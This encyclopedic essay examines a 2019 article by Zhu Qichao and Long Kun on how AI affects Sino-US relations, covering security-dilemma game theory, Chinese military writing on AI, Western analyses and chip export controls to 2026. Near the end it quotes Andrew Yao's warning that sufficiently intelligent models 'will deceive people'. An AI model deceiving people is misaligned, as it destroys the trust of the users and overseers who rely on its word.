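# Zhu Qichao and Long Kun on how artificial intelligence will affect Sino-US relations

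## The article, its authors and the setting of 2019

"How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Sino-U.S. Relations?" is a 2019 article by Zhu Qichao and Long Kun about competition between China and the United States in artificial intelligence (AI), the mistrust that can come with it, and the room left for the two countries to cooperate. It came out in the first issue of *China International Strategy Review*, an English-language journal from Peking University. Zhu works at a university of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, so foreign analysts of Chinese military thinking have a reason to read the article.

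### The journal and its first issue

*CISR Vol.1, No.1* (Institute of International and Strategic Studies at Peking University, 2019), the issue's list of contents, dates the article 1 July 2019. That may only be the day the listing went up, since Cui Zhinan (2019) announced on 28 June, in *English Journal CISR Published On Line*, that articles from the issue were already appearing online.

The issue marked forty years of diplomatic relations between Beijing and Washington, which began on 1 January 1979. Its contributors came from countries including China, the United States, India, Britain and Australia. Twelve of its fifteen listed pieces deal with US-China relations or China's rise. Their authors include Shivshankar Menon, a former national security adviser to India's prime minister; Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general; and American academics such as Stephen Brooks and Jonathan Kirshner.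 Most of the twelve cover diplomacy, trade or military ties. Zhu and Long's piece is the only one of the fifteen with a technology in its title.

The institute runs *China International Strategy Review*, and Springer Nature publishes it. According to its *Aims and scope*, the journal is meant to connect Chinese strategic perspectives with those of the rest of the world. The same statement cautions that the views in each article belong to its authors and should not be taken as the institute's.

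It is less clear how much outside review Zhu and Long's article received. The journal's editors describe their peer review as rigorous, and Cui promised that submissions for later issues would get double-blind review, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's names. But the first issue's authors wrote by invitation.

The disclaimer about views is standard, but the institute is close to the government. Its *2019 Review · Plans for 2020* lists Dai Bingguo, a former State Councillor (a senior member of China's cabinet), as honorary president. Two serving vice foreign ministers sat on its council. The institute counts the Foreign Ministry, the PLA's National Defense University and the PLA's Academy of Military Science among the bodies it advises. In its journal, well-connected Chinese scholars explain their views to foreign readers, alongside foreign writers who respond to them. An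 article there is worth reading as informed Chinese opinion, but its publication is not evidence that officials agreed with Zhu and Long.

The journal replaced only the English edition of a yearbook of the same name, since the Chinese edition continued after 2019. In *卷首语*, a preface to one of the Chinese volumes, Wang Jisi (2019) writes that the yearbook began in 2008, added an English edition in 2012 and became half-yearly in 2018. Wang is the institute's president and one of China's best-known scholars of the United States.

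### Zhu Qichao, Long Kun and the National University of Defense Technology

Zhu writes on military technology and national security, and had been writing on AI since at least 2017. In May of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go. A week later, in *AI and the next revolution in military defense*, an opinion piece for the newspaper China Daily, Zhu (2017) warned that AI would make wars quicker and crueller and that malware could corrupt the systems armies came to rely on. When a drone kills civilians, the pilot, the programmer, the procurement officer or the commander could be responsible, and Zhu worried that AI would make it even harder to decide who was. Zhu ended by calling for security talks among think tanks from all countries, cooperation on disaster warning and counter-terrorism, and an international law on AI weapons.

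The byline of that piece lists Zhu as director and professor at the Center for National Security and Strategic Studies of the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). In 2025 Zhu signed *AI Empowerment of National Security* as director of NUDT's think tank on defence science and technology strategy. Zhu was almost certainly at NUDT when the article with Long appeared in 2019, having held posts there both before and after, but the title that year could have been either of these or a third.

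Long Kun's affiliation is harder to establish. Writing with Zhu suggests a tie to NUDT but does not prove one, so only Zhu can confidently be described as an NUDT scholar.

NUDT is a PLA university in Changsha, in south-central China, and answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. It is best known for engineering and supercomputers, but it also has a College of Humanities and Social Sciences, where the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) profile *Liu Yangyue* lists an associate professor. Zhu's work on strategy and policy is closer to that college's fields than to engineering. A professor at NUDT works inside the military's academic system and presumably knows its debates, but does not necessarily speak for the PLA, let alone set its policy.

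### Relations between the two countries in 2019

US-China relations had worsened quickly. The yearbook's 2016 English edition opened with Wang (2016), *China-US Relations Have Entered a "New Normal"*, which described the international order and US-China relations as still stable. Less than three years later, Hu, Zhao and Wang (2019), in *冰冻三尺，非一日之寒* ("Three feet of ice do not form in one cold day"), judged that by the end of 2018 relations had sunk to a low rarely seen in forty years. They thought the best attainable outcome was struggle without a rupture.

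In *世界秩序的变局与中美关系的范式性转折*, an article on the changing world order, Da Wei (2019) also dated the turning point to 2018 and saw the trade confrontation as its most visible sign. The United States began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in July 2018. In May 2019 it restricted American sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, and by then the dispute was as much about technology as about trade.

AI entered the Sino-US dispute largely through the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in July 2017. The plan called for China to catch up in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) quotes the 2030 goal as making China "the world's primary AI innovation center". The goals in the quoted passage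 are economic and social.

Su and Yuan point out that the plan also covered national defence, singling out command and decision-making, "military deduction" (roughly, war-gaming) and defence equipment as areas for AI. China would pursue these uses through military-civil fusion, its policy of moving technology back and forth between civilian industry and the armed forces. That October Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress to speed up the development of an "intelligent" military, and the 2019 defence white paper used the term "intelligentised warfare". Intelligentization (智能化) is the PLA's word for modernising its forces with AI, a third stage after mechanization and informatization (computers and networks). An American official reading these statements could not easily separate the industrial policy from the weapons programme.

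An analysis from the Hoover Institution, an American research institute, suggests that the first American steps towards a national AI strategy increased Beijing's fear of falling behind at about the time of the 2017 plan. China's ambitions in turn worried Americans and added to calls for a national strategy, and in February 2019 Washington launched the American AI Initiative.

Many people in Washington were by then calling this an arms race. In January 2019, Hass and Balin (2019) objected in the Brookings Institution's *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence* that Cold War comparisons and talk of an arms race had "done more to conceal than clarify", mainly because the two countries were together pulling ahead of everyone else. Of roughly 4,500 AI companies worldwide, about half operated in the United States and a third in China, and the two countries' researchers and investors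 were closely linked. If each government treats every advance by the other as its own loss, it gives up the chance to learn from the other or to work together on shared problems.

Hass and Balin accepted that the rivalry was real and that the United States should guard its key technologies. They noted that it was already doing so through tighter screening of foreign investment, targeted tariffs, scrutiny of academic exchanges, and more prosecutions for economic espionage. They also thought American alarm was overdone, since China's plan was so far more ambition than achievement. They sounded really worried only about military matters. They wrote that the two countries already faced "an acute security dilemma" and that AI could worsen it by pushing each to hide its work and bring innovation under state control.

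An AI arms race, strictly speaking, is the competitive building of military AI in which each side builds because the other does. In 2019, people in Washington often used the phrase more loosely, to cover everything from quantum computing to commercial AI. The Cold War comparison was also current in Beijing. An (2019), in *The Future Has Come. Cooperation Hasn't*, observed in December that the city's scholars of US-China relations were intensively studying the lessons of the Cold War and the effects of new technologies, especially AI. The lessons of the Cold War were also the theme of the second issue of *China International Strategy Review*. In *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks reviewed the academic literature that has since developed around the comparison and found it open to challenge in numerous ways.

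### The security dilemma

The security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes to make itself safer make another feel less safe, so both arm and neither gains security. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950. He started from the fact that states have no authority above them to protect them, so each gathers power for its own safety. Its neighbours can see the power but cannot be sure of its purpose, so they prepare for the worst and gather power of their own. The first state then has more to fear than before and adds to its forces again, even if no state wants war or territory.

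Robert Jervis, another political scientist, asked in 1978 why the spiral is severe in some periods and mild in others. He identified two conditions. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending. If it is, a state that waits may lose everything, so even peaceful states have reason to strike early or arm heavily. The second is whether defensive forces look different from offensive ones. A fortress cannot be used to invade, so a state that builds one frightens its neighbours very little. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell the two kinds of force apart.

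Military AI does badly on the second condition. Software that helps a commander decide faster is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and outsiders cannot count it by satellite as they can missile silos. It is much harder to say how military AI does on the first condition.

Jervis used simple games to explain the problem, and a small one shows how it works. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Zhu and Long's article. Two states, A and B, each choose either to restrain themselves or to arm. Each cell gives the outcome's value to A, then to B, with higher numbers being better.

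| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A arms** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best. If A is sure that B will hold back, A gets 4 by holding back and only 3 by arming. The same goes for B, so mutual restraint can last. But if A expects B to arm, A gets nothing by holding back and 2 by arming. Mutual arming can therefore last too, even though both states would prefer mutual restraint.

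If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to A on average, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is therefore the better bet only when *p* is above two-thirds. Suppose A starts out 80 per cent confident that B will hold back. Restraint is worth 3.2 and arming 2.8, so A holds back. Then A hears of a secret military AI programme in B, and its confidence drops to 60 per cent. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and arming 2.6, so A arms, even though its own preferences haven't changed and B's quite possibly haven't either.

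The same arithmetic shows the effect of Jervis's first condition. If defence is strong, a state that restrains itself while the other arms is not ruined. If the value of that outcome to the state rises from 0 to 1, the confidence it needs to restrain itself falls from two-thirds to one-half.

A different change to the original table gives a state that arms alone 5 instead of 3, on the assumption that a lead in military AI would let it dictate terms. If its rival shows restraint, a state now gets 5 by arming and 4 by restraint. If its rival arms, it gets 2 by arming and 0 by restraint. Arming is better whatever the other side does, so A's confidence in B no longer matters, and the two states end up with 2 each when they could have had 4. Game theorists call this version the prisoner's dilemma. The earlier version is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who catch the stag only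 if they all stay at their posts.

Restraint can still pay in the prisoner's dilemma if the two states face the same choice repeatedly and each would respond to a single betrayal by arming permanently. With these numbers, it pays for any state that values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But each state has to be able to see what the other did in the last round, which is hard when the weapon is software.

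Which game the United States and China were playing in 2019 depends on how much each government believed it would gain from a military lead in AI, which a table can't settle. The two may have believed different things. The answer matters for policy because it affects how well confidence-building measures would work. These are steps short of a treaty, such as hotlines and exchanges of information, that lower the risk of misreading the other side. They work by raising *p*, which can be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they do little unless they also help each side catch the other cheating or make a lead less valuable.

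## What the article argues about competition, mistrust and cooperation

The Institute of International and Strategic Studies at Peking University posted a contents page for the journal's first issue that gives the title, authors and date of Zhu and Long's article, but no abstract. Without the article's text, it is impossible to tell which country they thought was ahead, how they explained mistrust or what they proposed, or to test their reasoning.

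Other Chinese writers of the period wrote about competition, mistrust and cooperation, as did Zhu in 2017. Their work suggests which arguments were circulating when Zhu and Long were writing, but it is not evidence that Zhu and Long made the same ones.

### Who was ahead

Chinese writers who compared the two countries generally put the United States ahead. In November 2019 Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, spoke on a panel in Beijing with Henry Kissinger and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In her published remarks, *傅莹在创新经济论坛上关于人工智能的发言* (2020), Fu ranked the United States first in AI innovation, with China behind it, and said China was strong in large-scale use of the technology.

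Military writers were more anxious. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* is a study of 140 Chinese journal articles published between 1988 and 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics. They measured China against the United States, and wrote much more about catching up than about overtaking it.

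There are reasons to discount this a little. People who write articles on military AI tend to believe in it, and a defence engineer who writes that China is dangerously behind is also making a case for more funding. The sample excludes secret material, so it is better evidence of what Chinese specialists were willing to publish than of what the PLA could do.

Still, the timing is consistent with a genuine Chinese reaction to American moves. There was little Chinese interest in the subject until 2015. The Pentagon announced its Third Offset Strategy in late 2014, and many Chinese strategists took it as a plan to use AI to keep America's military lead over China and Russia. AlphaGo's victories followed, and in 2016 the White House published two papers on AI policy. China published its own national plan the next year, and some analysts have found it strikingly similar to the American documents.

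Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University argued in 2016 that armies needed to move quickly on intelligentization. Hu said an army that lagged in mechanization could catch up by buying better equipment, and one that lagged in informatization could catch up by putting in the time. But an army that fell behind in intelligentization might never recover, because a war could come first.

If Hu was right, mistrust becomes much more dangerous. In the earlier illustrative stag hunt, restraint made sense for a state that was more than two-thirds confident that its rival would also show restraint. If falling behind is permanent, holding back while the rival arms might be worth −2 instead of 0. Restraint would then be worth 6*p* − 2 and arming would still be worth 2 + *p*, so the state would need to be more than 80 per cent confident. A level of trust that was previously enough for restraint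 could therefore be too low, even though neither side has become more aggressive.

Some in the Chinese debate did not accept the premise. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforming the PLA around a vague and inflated idea of AI could make it less efficient and more confused. If AI often disappoints in military use, a state can safely wait to see what its rival's programme achieves. But *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* found that few of the 140 articles were this cautious and most called for urgent action.

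The study also cites a 2021 article by W. Li and K. Long among Chinese works that share the view that AI could be a third military revolution, after gunpowder and nuclear weapons. K. Long may well be Long Kun, but this article was published two years after the one with Zhu and has a different co-author, so it is weak evidence of what the earlier article argues.

### How competition turns into mistrust

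The closest comparison on mistrust is a short essay by Li Zheng, a researcher at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank in Beijing. *How to Relieve the Security Dilemma of Sino-US Technology Competition* (Li, October 2019) applies the security dilemma directly to the two countries. Li argues that Washington sees China's technological development as a threat, and Beijing concludes that it has to develop faster in case Washington tries to hold it back, which alarms Washington further.

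Li traced the problem to dual use, where the same technology has both civilian and military uses. An American company may sell an AI system for commercial purposes, but the Pentagon has to consider what the Chinese military could do with it. Li pointed to tighter American export controls, prosecutions of Chinese technology companies and stricter visa checks on Chinese scientists as evidence of the resulting pressure. The essay, an opinion piece, cites no documents or figures for any of this.

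The dual-use argument is sound but incomplete. It matches the second of Jervis's conditions, since outsiders can't tell a defensive programme from an offensive one. However, Li then added a second American worry, that China's 5G projects and its "Digital Silk Road", a programme of digital infrastructure abroad, threaten America's global leadership and the monopoly of its companies. Reassurance can ease a security dilemma, but not this kind of conflict, because if Huawei wins a contract to build a country's network, its competitors lose that contract however peaceful China's intentions are.

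A bigger weakness is that Li judges the two governments by different standards. Li presents American policy as a list of hostile measures, and Chinese policy as commercial expansion or a response to American pressure, without mentioning China's own military AI or military-civil fusion. An American official who worried that civilian technology would reach the PLA was not simply misreading China, because the 2017 plan openly called for such transfers.

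The order of events also complicates Li's account. China adopted its plan a year before the United States began imposing tariffs, and well before the restrictions on Huawei, so those measures can't explain why China decided to speed up. The Third Offset fits Li's account better, because it came before the plan and Chinese strategists saw it as aimed at them. But the Americans who designed it were themselves worried about Chinese and Russian military advances. Each side can start its account with the other's move, as one would expect in a security dilemma, and this is a good reason to distrust any account in which only one country reacts.

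Fu's remarks lean the same way, but less strongly. Fu asked whether the two countries would work together or use technology to weaken each other, which puts responsibility on both. But Fu attributed the push for decoupling, the separation of the two economies, to a force within the United States.

Dual use is also only one of the ways AI can lead to mistrust. A government may not know how well its rival's systems work, or even its own, and fast automated systems leave less time to check whether an alarm is false. Li discussed none of this. Zhu had mentioned speed in the 2017 newspaper piece, but as a general danger of AI in war, not as a cause of Sino-US mistrust.

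### What cooperation could fix

Li made three proposals. The first was for China and the United States to explore international rules, including bans on AI in lethal weapons and in the systems that control nuclear weapons, and limits on the use of quantum computing in cyberwarfare. Li also wanted them to work through the United Nations and its expert groups. The second was to keep scientists in the two countries talking to each other, and the third was for the governments to encourage cooperation between technology companies, including charitable projects in poorer countries.

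Of the three proposals, only the rules deal directly with military use. Li did not explain how either government would check that the other was obeying them, which is a serious gap when the banned item is software. The gap matters less for nuclear control, because neither government wants an unreliable program involved in launching its own missiles. Each therefore has some reason to keep the rule even if it doubts the other. A ban on AI in lethal weapons would require much more trust, because a state that complied while its rival cheated could be at a disadvantage in battle. The two governments would also first have to agree on how much automation makes a weapon an AI weapon.

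More scientific exchange might make American officials less suspicious of China's intentions but more worried about its capabilities. Researchers who know each other's work are less likely to mistake an ordinary project for a secret breakthrough, and Li reasonably argued that contact also reduces misunderstanding of policy. But if Washington fears that American knowledge will end up in Chinese weapons, a visiting scientist could carry it there. Li asked the United States to lift its restrictions but suggested nothing China could do in return, such as showing which laboratories do military work.

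The proposal involving companies is the weakest. Li argued that companies, unlike governments, do not assume that one side's gain is the other's loss. This is hard to reconcile with Li's own description of an American digital map that shrinks as China's grows. Joint charity work might create some goodwill, but neither military would learn anything from it about what the other was building.

In a 2017 piece, Zhu had already called for legal limits on AI weapons and more contact outside government, though among all countries and not just China and the United States. If the 2019 article recommends weapons rules or expert dialogue, it repeats what Zhu had already said in print, and anything original would be in the details, such as who should talk first and how they would verify a promise.

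Fu was less optimistic that practical measures could come first, and thought the two governments had to decide whether they wanted coordination or confrontation before they could deal with the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises, some of which threatened humanity's survival, before they agreed on limits, and Fu asked whether it would take an even bigger crisis this time. The Cold War example can also support Li, though, since Washington and Moscow agreed on those limits while they were still rivals, without first settling their whole relationship.

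*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* suggests that the United States may instead be able to influence China by setting a good example on safety, because Chinese military writers follow American practice so closely. Washington could begin without a treaty. But Chinese strategists have mostly studied American AI to find out how to catch up. They might copy a testing procedure that makes weapons more reliable, since that also helps the PLA fight. They have much less reason to copy an American decision not to build a useful weapon, unless they can see that the Americans have kept to it.

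## How Western analysts have read and cited the article

There is no confirmed case of a Western analyst citing Zhu and Long's article. Two works to which it is relevant do not mention it. One is Kania (2020), *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, a Brookings Institution paper whose 140 notes cover a wide range of Chinese military and technical writing. The other is *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, the Lancaster University study of 140 Chinese journal articles. Other analysts may have cited the article, so these two omissions are only weak evidence that Western readers ignored it. Without a citation to examine, nobody can tell whether Western readers took it as scholarship, as a sign of PLA thinking or as a message to foreigners.

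The Lancaster study cites a 2021 article by W. Li and K. Long, but that is a different paper, written in Chinese for Chinese readers, so it doesn't count as a citation of Zhu and Long's article.

### The sources Kania chose

Kania wrote that Chinese officers and strategists were starting to debate AI's threat to strategic stability, the condition in which rivals have little incentive to strike first or build up arms. The source Kania cited was a Chinese-language article from January 2019 by Luo Xi and Liao Junjun, who worked at the PLA's Academy of Military Science and its Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. Kania did not cite Zhu and Long's article there, although an article on AI and Sino-US relations by an NUDT professor might have seemed a natural source.

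Zhu's employer, NUDT, is unlikely to have been the problem, since Kania lists it among the PLA's authoritative institutions, beside the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University. The language may have mattered more. In 2016 China Daily quoted a missile designer promising that China's future cruise missiles would have a high level of AI and autonomy. Kania remarked in a note that the quote's publication in English seemed to show it was meant for a Western audience. Kania also warned that reports in Chinese state-linked media may be intended to mislead, and pointed to an English-language story about a "shark swarm" of unmanned boats.

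Zhu's 2017 opinion piece also appeared in China Daily, but it made a different kind of claim. Foreign readers cannot check how autonomous a missile is, and a government may want to exaggerate it, but they can judge the logic and evidence of an argument about why two countries mistrust each other, regardless of its author or intended audience. Suspicion of English-language texts makes most sense when they describe secret capabilities or the government's own intentions.

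To support the point that China was trying to play a bigger part in the global governance of AI, Kania cited an essay that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, published on an English-language website in December 2019. Kania could have used Zhu and Long's article in the same way, as evidence of how informed Chinese scholars present the issue abroad.

### Reading Chinese journals in bulk

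Other analysts have surveyed dozens of Chinese journal articles at a time. In *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Ryan Fedasiuk applied a common set of questions to 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities. The questions covered how the writers expected AI to affect military capabilities and strategic stability.

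They expected AI to make it easier to find and strike targets, but to undermine strategic stability. They most often argued that it could lead to miscalculation or escalation and could weaken a country's ability to retaliate after an attack. They worried in particular that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, expose its command systems or leave it less time to respond. One weapon that alarmed them was the AGM-158C, an American anti-ship missile that uses AI.

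Fedasiuk also found that these writers tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections. He compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", when many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. The Chinese writers often used the supposed American lead to justify faster research.

That finding creates a problem for the study's own advice. Fedasiuk recommended that the United States avoid arms racing, for example by thinking carefully before it builds a system to track China's mobile missile launchers automatically. He also wanted to preserve America's lead by restricting the PLA's access to data, skilled people and advanced chips. If Chinese writers use the gap to argue for more spending, preserving it lets them keep making that argument. The restrictions might still slow the PLA more than they motivate it,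 but a set of journal articles can't show which effect is larger.

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, also a CSET study, Bresnick (2024) searched China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the country's largest academic database, for articles from 2020 to 2022. Bresnick read 130 relevant Chinese-language articles in full, then concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, defence industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had authors with other employers or no stated affiliation.

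Many of the writers thought that AI offered China a chance to catch up with or overtake the United States, but feared that the PLA was still behind. They worried about poor military data, weak testing and communications that might fail in a major war. Many also worried that using AI that commanders couldn't trust could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or hit China's own forces. Bresnick noted that these concerns conflicted with some American accounts of Chinese attitudes.

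The 59 articles, 45 per cent of the 130, were the ones that discussed obstacles, so their writers' doubts are to be expected. The study can't be used to estimate how common such doubts were among Chinese specialists generally. Bresnick also counted some recommendations as admissions of weakness, reasoning that openly criticising the PLA could damage a writer's career. This is sensible but can be taken too far, since an engineer may recommend better sensors because sensors are their field, not because they think the present ones are poor.

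The Lancaster study relied partly on Chinese word-counting software, which processed the text of its articles, more than 800,000 characters. Ninety of the 140 articles mentioned the United States, and they named it more often than all other countries combined. The counts show how much attention Chinese writers paid to America, but they can't separate fear from admiration. Finding both required reading the articles. The study concluded that anxiety about losing ground was driving both countries to invest in military AI, and that this security dilemma could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

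The study's rule that a title had to contain both "intelligent" and "military" was also rather crude, and could miss some of the writing most relevant to escalation. Luo and Liao's article on the security risks of AI in war would have failed the test because its title uses the word for "war" (战争) instead of "military". The 2021 article by Li and Long has both words in its title.

Su and Yuan's 2023 annotated bibliography for the European Leadership Network, a non-governmental security organisation, is one of four guides to national thinking on AI in nuclear decision-making. The others cover France, Russia and Britain. The US State Department's arms control bureau funded the project. Because the bibliography describes sources one at a time, readers can follow an individual author's argument, which tends to be harder with a large sample. However, they can't use it to judge how common a view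 is.

Analysts still survey large numbers of articles together. The American research organisation RAND (2026) examined more than 100 articles published in 16 PLA-affiliated journals between January 2024 and July 2025. It also drew on opinion pieces, media reports and speeches by senior officers, which helps when journal authors and commanders disagree.

Most of these selection rules would have kept Zhu and Long's article out, whatever its quality.

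| Work | What it covers | Could it have included the 2019 article? |
|---|---|---|
| Kania | Chinese and English sources of the author's choice | Yes, but it did not |
| CSET (Fedasiuk) | 58 journal articles, 2016–2020 | The date and Zhu's job fit; the language may not |
| Bresnick | 130 Chinese-language articles, 2020–2022 | No: wrong language and too early |
| Lancaster study | 140 articles with two Chinese words in the title, 1988–2022 | No: English title |
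| European Leadership Network | Chinese thinking on AI and nuclear decisions | Only if it bears on nuclear decisions |
| RAND | Over 100 articles in PLA-affiliated journals, 2024–2025 | No: wrong journal and too early |

It is unclear whether Fedasiuk's sample included the article. The executive summary defines the sample by date and by the authors' jobs, and doesn't mention language. But Fedasiuk wanted to learn what people involved in China's military AI were writing about it, and was unlikely to look for that in an English-language journal of international relations.

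### The "cheap talk" objection

Analysts prefer Chinese-language journals partly because critics dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". In game theory, cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender and doesn't bind the sender to anything. If a government would call for cooperation whether or not it planned to cooperate, its rival would learn nothing about its plans from the call.

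The earlier stag hunt example shows why a rival might be suspicious. A state that arms gets 3 if the other side holds back, but only 2 if the other side arms too. So even a state that has already decided to arm benefits if its rival believes it will hold back, which gives it a reason to sound peaceful.

A peaceful statement should count for more when a state with other plans would be less likely to make it. Suppose the United States is 60 per cent confident that China will show restraint, but needs to be two-thirds confident to show restraint itself. If China would publish conciliatory articles whatever it planned, American confidence should stay at 60 per cent. If a China that planned to arm would be only half as likely to publish them as one that planned restraint, confidence should rise to 75 per cent, which is enough for the United States to hold back.

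Kania describes a case that invites suspicion. At United Nations talks in April 2018, China's delegation said it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its definition covered only weapons that operated with no human control at any stage, struck indiscriminately, kept learning beyond human expectations and could not be stopped once started. No military seems to want a weapon it can't stop, so China could support such a ban and carry on with almost everything the PLA was developing.

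Kania also offered a more charitable explanation, that China's Foreign Ministry may not have had a clear position because the military had sometimes sidelined it on these questions. In that case, the diplomats might have been sincere but unable to speak for the people building the weapons. The same could be true of scholars such as Zhu, who may have believed everything in the article but had no influence over what the PLA bought.

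Fedasiuk answered the objection by suggesting that analysts also read the writing of the officers, engineers and academics involved in the daily work, because high-level plans are poor guides to what a military actually develops. Bresnick later explained that this should help because articles in Chinese journals are mainly for other Chinese specialists, and their authors have little reason to mislead one another about the technology.

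This is a good answer to the charge that the authors are performing for foreign readers, but it deals less well with domestic pressures. An author may want funding or promotion, or may avoid criticising official policy. Bresnick acknowledged that censorship and self-censorship could distort the sample, and that even PLA authors might not know about the latest systems or have permission to discuss them. Bresnick therefore did not claim that the authors had any influence within the PLA. Anyone could also buy access to much of this literature, so a cautious author might have assumed that some foreigners were reading it.

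Fedasiuk's reply doesn't cover Zhu and Long's article. They wrote it in English for a journal aimed at foreign readers, so it is open to the objection that Fedasiuk was trying to avoid.

Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, approached the problem differently. His report *Understanding China's AI Strategy* drew on private meetings with Chinese officials and scholars. It came out in February 2019, about five months before Zhu and Long's article, so it couldn't have cited the article. In a private meeting, a visitor can ask follow-up questions and may hear things that nobody would print. But the Chinese participants still know they are talking to an American, and their institutions may have chosen who attends. Readers also have to trust the visitor's account, whereas anyone can check the wording of a published article.

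Some Western readers are looking mainly for openings for cooperation. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, collects Chinese public statements that favour cooperation. One is a warning by the computer scientist Andrew Yao that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Even non-binding statements can help identify people who might be willing to talk and give foreign diplomats words to quote back to Beijing. They are much weaker evidence of what China will do, and a collection of promising statements leaves out the discouraging ones by design.

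### What one English-language article can show

Zhu and Long's article shows, at most, what a military academic and a co-author were willing to tell foreigners in 2019, and what a well-connected Chinese journal was willing to print. It is somewhat useful as a guide to what was acceptable to say, because scholars at PLA institutions do not write freely about relations with the United States. It can't show that PLA commanders, or even most of Zhu's colleagues, agreed.

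Readers could learn more by comparing the article with what Zhu and Long wrote in Chinese. If they gave Chinese officers the same warnings about an arms race, it would be harder to dismiss the English version as a performance. If the warnings appeared only in English, that suspicion would be stronger. The comparison should cover work from about the same time, since an author can honestly change position in two or three years and Sino-US relations were changing quickly.

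A Chinese scholar risks almost nothing by praising cooperation, because Chinese diplomats do the same. Admitting that the PLA's own secrecy adds to American mistrust would be riskier at home, so it would be better evidence of what the author really thought. An American official would also learn more from a specific proposal, such as an exchange of information on how each side tests its weapons, than from a general appeal, because the official could ask Beijing whether it accepted the proposal.

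Kania recommended discussing military AI in Track II dialogues, which are regular talks between non-officials such as scholars and retired officers, and later in talks between the governments. An article like Zhu and Long's could help the American side decide whom to invite and anticipate what they might be ready to discuss. The American participants could then ask whether anyone in the PLA with authority over weapons agreed with Zhu and Long.

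## How the claims compare with events since 2019

Seven years of events now provide evidence on the question in Zhu and Long's title, but judging their forecasts against it requires knowing what they forecast. The evidence also bears on arguments that other Chinese writers were making at the time, such as Li Zheng's view that American restrictions and Chinese technological development would reinforce each other. However, a prediction can come true for reasons other than the ones its author gave. Someone who said in 2019 that Washington would tighten its controls because it misread China's intentions would look right today, even if Washington tightened them because it read those intentions correctly.

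### Chips and armed forces

The rivalry has been most visible in computer chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Earlier American measures had mostly targeted particular goods or companies, such as Huawei. The new controls restricted China's access to computing power itself, which companies need to train leading AI systems and armies can also use.

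The United States has since both loosened and tightened its controls on AI chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department said it would not enforce a rule on worldwide access to AI chips that the Biden administration had issued in its last days. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, says in The Standard's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms* that this let the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence, "very likely at scale". New guidance in May 2026 moved to stop those sales, but data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

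Between those two dates, Washington made it easier to sell advanced chips to China itself. From January 2026, officials would review exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Exporters had to meet conditions, including third-party testing in the United States and proof that there were enough chips for American buyers.

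The latest tightening took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule would stop companies from getting round the controls by renting computing power in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres with advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent company. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, welcomed the rule and called China "our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

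Some of this looks like the spiral Li described. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators were arguing in July that more curbs would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chip industry. But China had wanted an advanced chip industry well before 2022, so the controls can't explain the whole effort. The loosening in January doesn't fit a simple spiral of fear either. A government that thought every chip strengthened an enemy's army would hardly let it buy H200s, so commercial interests must have mattered too.

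Xi told a Politburo study session on 30 July 2026 that the PLA should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an "intelligent military system", according to Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), which doesn't mention AI by name. Varma (2026) wrote in an Indian newspaper article, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*, that unmanned technologies "broadly mean AI tools". This is reasonable given what the PLA means by intelligentization, but a remotely piloted drone needs very little AI. Xi had also called for an intelligent military in 2017, so the July speech is weak evidence that China sped up in response to any particular American move, though it is good evidence that the policy continues.

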